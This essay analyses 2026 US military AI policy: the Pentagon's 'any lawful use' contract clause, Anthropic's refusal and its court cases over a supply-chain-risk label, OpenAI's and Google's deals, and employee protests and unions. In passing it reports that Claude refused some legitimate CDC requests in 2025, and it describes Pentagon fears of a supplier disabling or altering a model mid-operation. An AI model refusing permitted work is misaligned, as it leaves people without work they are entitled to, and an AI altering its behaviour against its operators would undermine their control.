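Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." It bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also addresses a quite different issue, suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Hegseth wanted models without those limits, and ordered the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The clause that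 Anthropic refused came from this order.

The strategy mocks the Pentagon's responsible AI rules and does not mention the five principles or the directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had published the toolkit, to make all existing AI guidance, including those rules, consistent with the strategy.

The clause does not itself remove any of the Pentagon's limits on its own conduct. An official told Washington Technology that the point was for the Pentagon, not its suppliers, to decide on lawful use and safeguards, and that who would write those safeguards was a separate conversation. That is a reasonable position for a government, since a democracy might prefer that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a software company, decide how its army fights.

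The position is reassuring only if the Pentagon's own safeguards are strong, and Hegseth was weakening them at the same time. His new Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive both the principles and the directive, since neither is a statute. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) takes the new clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force, while the older preference for human control formally remains. Commanders could then interpret that preference in different ways, or ignore it.

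Much also depends on who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon replaced several of its top military lawyers in 2025 and sharply reduced its inspector general's office. It also cut the office that oversees weapons testing by about half, and its latest budget request would reduce that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

A former senior defense official told Washington Technology that policy is "window dressing" compared with testing standards. The official was not very worried about the cuts, because the armed services do the first tests themselves and don't want software that harms their own troops. But concern for their own troops gives the services much less reason to catch faults that harm only civilians.

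On January 29, Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board and the older Defense Science Board into a new board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) describes the merger as an end to the "alphabet‑soup era" of overlapping groups. The new board has 33 appointees, and its first assignments concern a missile test site in the Pacific and the delivery of software. The Department praised the new members' private-sector agility as essential for "bypassing bureaucratic blockers" and did not mention AI ethics. Even before the merger, the 2019 advisers had no continuing role in protecting their principles.

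### What is still in force?

In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump formally rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had signed in 2024, along with its associated guidance. The rescinded policy was not the board's. The guidance presumably includes a framework that barred federal agencies from some uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

In the same document, the White House ordered Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Agencies must also update all their other AI policies and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that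 want to limit how the government uses their products.

| Rule | Who created it | Status after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI principles, 2020 | The Defense Innovation Board proposed them and Esper adopted them | Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum withdraws them by name |
| Responsible AI strategy, 2022 | Pentagon officials | Not withdrawn by name, but officials must make it fit the January strategy |
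| Directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 and 2023 | Pentagon officials, who added the principles in 2023 | Trump ordered an update and yearly reviews |
| National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 | Biden | Rescinded |
| Notification of waivers of the directive | Congress, in the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Law |

Rules can stay in place but lose much of their meaning. After Trump ordered the update, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which it has never clearly defined. A commander could exercise that judgment when launching a drone swarm and have no part in choosing its individual targets.

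Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough for a careful rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that an enemy might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause such incidents.

### Lasting habits or temporary patrons?

The advisers may have changed how the Pentagon thinks, even if its leaders no longer cite them. The June memorandum offers some support for this view, since it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and keeps commanders accountable. These requirements match the board's principles of reliability, governability and responsibility fairly well. An Air Force web page still listed the Responsible AI documents after Hegseth published his strategy. Engineers and testers who don't read a secretary's memos may also keep habits they formed over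 six years, though this would be very hard to measure.

The match is weaker for the other two principles. The board's concern about bias that harms people has become a ban on "ideological bias," and the memorandum has no clear equivalent of traceability. The ideas that remain are mostly ones a commander would want anyway, such as weapons that work reliably and can be stopped. "Reliable" and "robust" were also ordinary engineering terms long before 2019, so their use in 2026 isn't strong evidence of the board's influence.

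The other reading is that advice without a statute lasts only as long as officials want it. The timeline fits this reading better. Trump was president both when Esper adopted the principles and when Hegseth ignored them, so party alone does not explain the change. The principles lasted under defense leaders who wanted them, partly to win over technology companies. By 2026 companies were competing for Pentagon contracts, so reassuring them mattered less.

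The directive has outlasted the principles. It has been in place since 2012, under three presidents, probably because it makes particular officials responsible for approving particular weapons. A program manager who skips a required review breaks a rule, but may face no consequences for ignoring the principles. A president can still order a new version of the directive in 90 days, however, and yearly reviews will give each administration more chances to update or loosen it.

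A statute is harder to undo than a directive. Congress has already passed one requiring notification of waivers, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to set its directive aside quietly. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require fail-safe controls, ways for people to stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These requirements resemble the board's principles of governability and traceability, though the senators may have reached them independently. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and isn't very concerned about the rewrite. But he thinks Congress could usefully guarantee that people decide on the use of force.

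The bill's future was uncertain. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and on October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits. Senator Mike Rounds pointed out that new technology may make any detailed rule obsolete within six months. A law could partly avoid this by specifying who must approve a weapon and what records they must keep, and leaving the technical tests to officials.

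In its first recommendation, the board asked for formal steps "to ensure the lasting nature" of its principles, so its members understood that the principles might not last. They made the request to the Pentagon, which could issue a memorandum and a directive but could not pass a law.

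## Can an AI company that supplies the military hold it to conditions?

The Defense Innovation Board could only advise the Pentagon, but a company can refuse to sell to it. This matters to alignment researchers because many deal with the military only through their employer's contracts. They rarely negotiate those contracts, but they often know best what a model can't do reliably, and their employer can use that knowledge to write a use restriction. Anthropic wrote restrictions on this basis, and in 2026 it lost its Pentagon contracts over two of them.

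### What Anthropic's restrictions could do

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic got Claude onto classified networks by working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, as Vincent reported in DefenseScoop in October 2026. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, versions of the model made for national security work. Anthropic got a $200 million contract in July, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got similar ones that summer.

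Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, monitoring software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. The monitoring is much weaker on Claude Gov, where it only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see and can't block anything. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

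Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it can't change or shut down a model it has delivered. If the Pentagon broke the restrictions, Anthropic might find out only from a journalist or a whistleblower. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike that hit a girls' school in Iran, he didn't know.

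### The deadline

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

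Hegseth, whose January strategy had required such a clause in AI contracts, met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, these threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the company is essential to national security.

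Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

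### Why each side would not give way

Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible new things that "existing law was not written to address." For example, a government can buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases, and could use AI to combine these records into profiles of almost everyone.

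Alignment researchers can support the first reason with tests, but it will weaken as models improve. The second reason would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. However, it is a judgment about law and democracy, on which an AI company has no special authority.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company," according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and Congress can change the law if it permits too much surveillance.

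The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions should have interfered little with its plans.

But someone has to interpret a restriction. Suppose analysts use Claude to search a million intercepted messages for a foreign spy ring, and 50,000 of the messages involve Americans. The Pentagon might call this foreign intelligence while its supplier calls it mass surveillance, and the analysts may not have time to settle the dispute. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. *AFPI Responds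 to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute (Thayer, 2026), argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Michael also feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

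The fear of sabotage was the weakest part of the Pentagon's case, since Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. A milder worry is more reasonable, because a new model may refuse requests the old one accepted. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

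### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it.

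The other case went to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit, which ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25 under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so good intentions were no defense. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

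Anthropic had pointed out that it had no "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. By this logic, training models to decline certain tasks, which is a normal part of alignment work, could count as evidence that a supplier is a security risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

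On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

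Neither court held that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's conditions. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. If Anthropic won completely, refusing would do it less harm, but it would still have no say over what the Pentagon does with another company's model.

### The June memorandum

Trump's memorandum of June 5 applied much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. Its rule that no company may be able to disable a military AI system doesn't mention usage policies, and the White House let agencies enforce it "through contractual clauses or other means." A company could argue that the rule still allows purely contractual limits because they don't physically prevent anything. This would be harder to argue about a model trained to refuse a lawful task.

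The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy also covers subcontractors, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or urgent operations. A company whose model the government badly wants may therefore keep some bargaining power. In April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for cyber defense.

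In the same memorandum, Trump prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance." The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The prohibition also doesn't address Anthropic's concern, which was about lawful surveillance.

Trump also told agencies to buy advanced models from several companies. This is sensible protection against a supplier that fails, but it makes conditions much harder to impose. Suppose each supplier independently has a 50% chance of insisting on a certain limit. With one supplier, there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon must accept the limit or do without. With four equally good suppliers, the chance is only about 6%, because all four would have to insist. In reality, companies watch one another, so one company's refusal might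 encourage the others to hold out or tempt them to take the business.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI says that its agreement for classified networks forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI would enforce these limits. The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated February 27.

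Less is known about Google's terms. The Google documents released to The Intercept contain no oversight section, but they don't include Google's agreement for classified networks, which may have one. According to Turner, Google signed that agreement without binding limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

| Company | Stated limits | How it can enforce them | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
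| Anthropic, before the ban | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Only through the contract | Lin's findings |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Through the contract, its own safeguards and its engineers on site | Excerpts and a heavily redacted contract |
| Google | No binding limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Turner | Unknown | Documents from the 2025 contract, but not the classified agreement |

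The Pentagon also tried to influence how OpenAI's model would behave. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in which the Pentagon asked for a version with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, so it is unclear whether the clause took effect.

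### Can OpenAI's safeguards enforce its limits?

The best public defense of OpenAI's approach comes from Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher there who was writing in a personal capacity. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he says he would rather OpenAI did no work on weapons or spying. But he thinks the deal could still do some good, and that this depends more on the safeguards OpenAI builds than on the wording of the contract.

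Barak doesn't think the limit on autonomous weapons matters much in practice. OpenAI's models run in the cloud, whereas an autonomous drone needs a model on board to keep working when an enemy jams its communications. He worries more about surveillance. He argues that safeguards could catch surveillance of a whole population even if they missed many individual requests, because it takes a huge number of them. He was also glad that OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now.

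People who commented on the post raised several objections:

- A contractor usually can't end a government contract because the government broke it, according to a procurement expert whom one commenter quoted. This type of contract may be an exception.
- If the wording is ambiguous, OpenAI may hesitate to end the contract, because it could owe heavy damages if it lost in court.
- Surveillance can look just like ordinary data analysis, especially if OpenAI keeps no record of the requests.

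One of them doubted that OpenAI would have even a 50% chance of stopping the Pentagon if it was determined to carry out legal mass surveillance. Barak agreed that the wording would matter in court, but he thought a lawsuit was very unlikely, and that if one happened it would at least expose the surveillance. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the safeguards would be enough.

The most serious objection seems to be that violations are hard to detect. A request to match names with addresses looks the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI's on-site engineers might notice the difference, which gives OpenAI an advantage that Anthropic lacked. But their main job is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules may keep them from telling colleagues what they see.

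The 2025 contracts also give all four companies a way to influence the Pentagon without relying on restrictions. The companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models and take part in joint exercises. An alignment researcher could use this work to warn officials how a model might fail before they rely on it. Khlaaf objected in The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

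### What the refusal cost and changed

Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It still refused to suspend the label because it gave more weight to the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. Lin's rulings limited the damage by letting military contractors keep using Claude for other work.

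Rivals replaced Anthropic, but the Pentagon needed months to switch. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran despite the ban. The Pentagon's technology chief said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September 10 (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

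Anthropic therefore had leverage for a while. The Pentagon depended on Claude during a war, and Michael was still trying to make a deal after Hegseth had signed the designation. But that leverage wasn't enough to win the two restrictions, and the next company to refuse will probably have less, because at least seven suppliers now have agreements to run AI on classified networks and the appeals court has upheld a severe penalty.

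It is unclear whether the military respected Anthropic's restrictions. Using Claude to identify targets would not have broken them if people approved each strike, and there is no public evidence of mass surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may also have affected OpenAI, which publicly adopted similar limits. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, while Barak hoped the publicity would raise standards across the industry, though both had a stake in how those safeguards were judged. The dispute made OpenAI's promises public, so its employees and customers can hold the company to them, even if they can't see whether the Pentagon complies.

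## What have pledges, protests and resignations changed?

Employees can try to force a company to put conditions on its military work. Their best-known success came at Google in 2018, after about three months of public protest.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its 1,100 drones recorded far more footage than its analysts could study. It wanted machine-learning software to help them interpret the images so that air strikes against the Islamic State would be more accurate. Google won a contract that September and tried to hide its role behind a contractor, ECS Federal, as The Intercept (2018) reported.

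Journalists exposed Google's work on a Pentagon AI project in March 2018. By early April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." According to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), the letter eventually had about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen people resigned. Academics wrote their own letter, which added a call for a treaty against autonomous weapons. It had just over 90 signatures when they released it in May and more than 700 by June.

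On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would finish its 18-month contract and not renew it. A week later Pichai published AI principles, pledging that Google would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." But he wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The staff had asked for more. That October Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It cited the principles, but also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications.

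The military had plenty of other suppliers. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Palantir took over as the main supplier, and its Maven Smart System now combines drone video with other intelligence to help commanders choose targets. In 2024 Palantir won a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion through 2029, or roughly $260 million a year if the military spends all of it. Google's executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but they privately expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The protest therefore seems to have changed who got the money much more than how much the Pentagon spent. Google's exit may have delayed the program, though nothing public shows by how much.

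The AI principles lasted nearly seven years, but they did not stop Google from winning part of a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion and shared by four companies. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles." Google now apparently asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* objects that the company can't weigh harms it can't see, because the military won't tell Google what its models do on classified networks.

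### Pledges by researchers

In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Governments were already discussing such weapons at the United Nations. Those talks had not produced a treaty by April 2026, when Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon.

A much smaller group got a faster result in April 2018. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a center for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control." He did so almost immediately, and they called off the boycott within days.

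The KAIST boycott worked partly because the researchers could withhold contact with foreign colleagues, which the university needed. The demand was also easy to meet, since KAIST's president said the university had never intended to build lethal autonomous weapons, and the organizers did not ask him to close the research center that had prompted the boycott. They got a public promise that colleagues could hold KAIST to, but it is unclear whether the boycott changed any research.

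Those who signed the July 2018 pledge committed to more, promising to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They included 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organizations. Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed. So did Elon Musk, who now runs a company that supplies AI to the Pentagon for any lawful operational use and helps lead its study of future warfare.

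Whether Google DeepMind has broken its pledge depends on what "support" means. One of its researchers told a journalist that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone, so Google may not yet have helped anyone build an autonomous weapon. But Google gave up the power to forbid that use. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, thinks this appears to violate the pledge. He argues that signatories who stay should explain how their work is consistent with the pledge or admit that they no longer hold it. That seems reasonable. The pledge doesn't define support or appoint anyone to judge disputes, so a signatory can gradually abandon it without having to say so.

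Dean came closest to acting on the pledge. Turner organized a petition in February 2026 asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits, and about 250 colleagues signed it. In March, Dean signed a legal brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google made its own deal anyway, and Dean stayed until August, when Fortune (2026) reported that he was leaving. Turner credits Dean with honoring the pledge but acknowledges that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

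Turner also describes how a group of prominent researchers failed to act. In September 2025, more than 300 people, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates, had signed a call for international limits on uses of AI such as lethal autonomous weapons. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was holding a conference when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, called the threat an "extortion racket" on stage. An official promised to poll members on a public statement, but according to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement appeared. This is only Turner's account, and Russell had warned Turner that he might not have time before the deadline. Still, signing a principle that names no government takes much less courage than criticizing a particular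 government during a dispute.

### Protests over Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Employees began objecting that year, and many more did after the war in Gaza started in 2023. In April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the day after the sit-ins. By the organizers' count, it fired about 50 in all.

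Microsoft also fired protesters. Hossam Nasr, an engineer who helped start a staff campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, told In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that he lost his job in October 2024, the day after he organized a vigil for Palestinians on the company's campus. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.)

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a review, while employees occupied part of its campus and then its president's office. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

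This is a rare case of a technology company withdrawing a service from a military that was already using it. The campaign wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but the company ended only part of its work for one unit, which reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon. Microsoft's president credited the *Guardian*'s reporting rather than the protests. He had a reason not to credit people who had just occupied his office, but the timing supports his account, since staff had protested for well over a year with little result and Microsoft acted within two months of the report.

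### Google's second revolt

In April 2026, news leaked that Google was close to a deal for classified work, and employees tried to repeat the success of 2018. Around 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. An unnamed DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google signed the deal and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

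| | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main staff letter | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of the workforce | Nearly 5% of 85,000 | About 0.5% of roughly 190,000 |
| Public resignations over it | About a dozen | At least three |
| Rivals' position | Many were interested | Several had accepted similar terms |
| Risk of refusing | Lost business | Lost business and perhaps a government blacklist |
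| Result | Google left | Google signed |

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, thinks layoffs have since weakened tech workers. She also says Google learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal, or even about the letter. If so, the low number of signatures partly reflects how hard it had become to reach people, and is a weaker measure of how many would have objected.

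The people who resigned had different reasons. Turner left on June 9 because Google had accepted a deal without binding limits. That same week René Mayrhofer, a former director of Android platform security, announced that he was leaving. He is a pacifist who won't work for militaries that fight offensive wars, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He also complained that top managers now made such decisions without internal debate.

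Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what militaries could do with AI that works, saying that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war." An alignment researcher could not meet this objection by making the models more obedient. She also told colleagues that she no longer expected general-purpose AI to benefit society.

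### The union at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London want more permanent leverage through a union. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union held a ballot open only to its members there, and 98% of those who voted backed a bid for recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

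Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). On December 1, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the London office would vote soon. A simple majority of those voting would give the union the right to negotiate for about 1,200 people.

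Winning the vote may not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that the union could bargain only about matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company probably has a good case, because Britain's compulsory recognition process covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. A right to refuse certain projects seems the most achievable demand, since it concerns what individual employees do and leaves the choice of customers to Google. It would also let alignment researchers keep working on civilian safety at the company and decline a targeting project without risking their jobs.

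### When do staff have leverage?

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage has never been very direct and comes from making a controversial project cost more than it is worth. This was easier in 2018. To use an invented figure, suppose each resignation costs Google $1 million in recruiting and lost time. The dozen resignations over Maven would have cost $12 million, more than the original $9 million contract but less than a twentieth of the yearly revenue Google hoped for. In 2026, Google could see that Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars after it refused the Pentagon. Google would need to lose 1,000 people before signing cost it as much as a hypothetical $1 billion penalty for refusing.

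Turner concentrated on Dean because a few people are worth far more than $1 million to an AI company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost around 5% of its stock market value in August on the news that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind, which came out alongside Dean's departure. But a company can buy off a group. Turner imagined Google offering senior people $15 million each to stay. Ten bonuses would cost $150 million, much less than the $1 billion penalty, and the group might break up once two or three people accepted. He therefore wanted a plan that needed only one person, and it failed when that person did not force the issue.

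Scarce skills may not protect staff for long. DeepMind has had no layoffs for years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry about people leaving. Some employees there want a union now, before the company can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

Solidarity across companies had a visible effect for a few weeks in 2026. Staff from Google and OpenAI, including 18 people at DeepMind, signed the brief supporting Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that this added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which dated back to Maven. Google still reached a deal six weeks later. The Pentagon would run out of suppliers only if staff at every capable company held out, and Turner concedes that Musk's xAI would have supplied its models regardless. Each company that signs a deal also gives the next one an excuse, and by late April Google could point to OpenAI and xAI.

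Public attention seems to have mattered more. OpenAI faced staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation over its Pentagon deal in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google kept quiet about its own agreement and got less criticism, although two experts told Nolan that its terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the companies differ in other ways and OpenAI had published only part of its contract. But it fits what happened at Microsoft, where managers acted after a newspaper reported a specific abuse.

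The risk of refusing also depends on the customer. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit with little fear of punishment, but the Pentagon had just shown that it would try to cripple an American company for refusing. Staff who want their employer to refuse the Pentagon are therefore asking for something much riskier than Google's staff asked for in 2018.

### Do resignations leave less careful people in charge?

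Gregory Allen, who wanted researchers to help keep the military within ethical limits, wrote in Nature that withdrawals like Google's create "a great moral hazard." The same worry applies to individual resignations, since the employees who remain may be the least likely to object.

Departures in 2026 were too few to change the average employee much. The loss of organizers may matter more. Turner ran the petition to Dean and recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatories of the Anthropic brief, and Liguori left the union effort shortly before its most important vote. If a few such people leave, a company may not become noticeably less careful, but it may have nobody to start the next petition.

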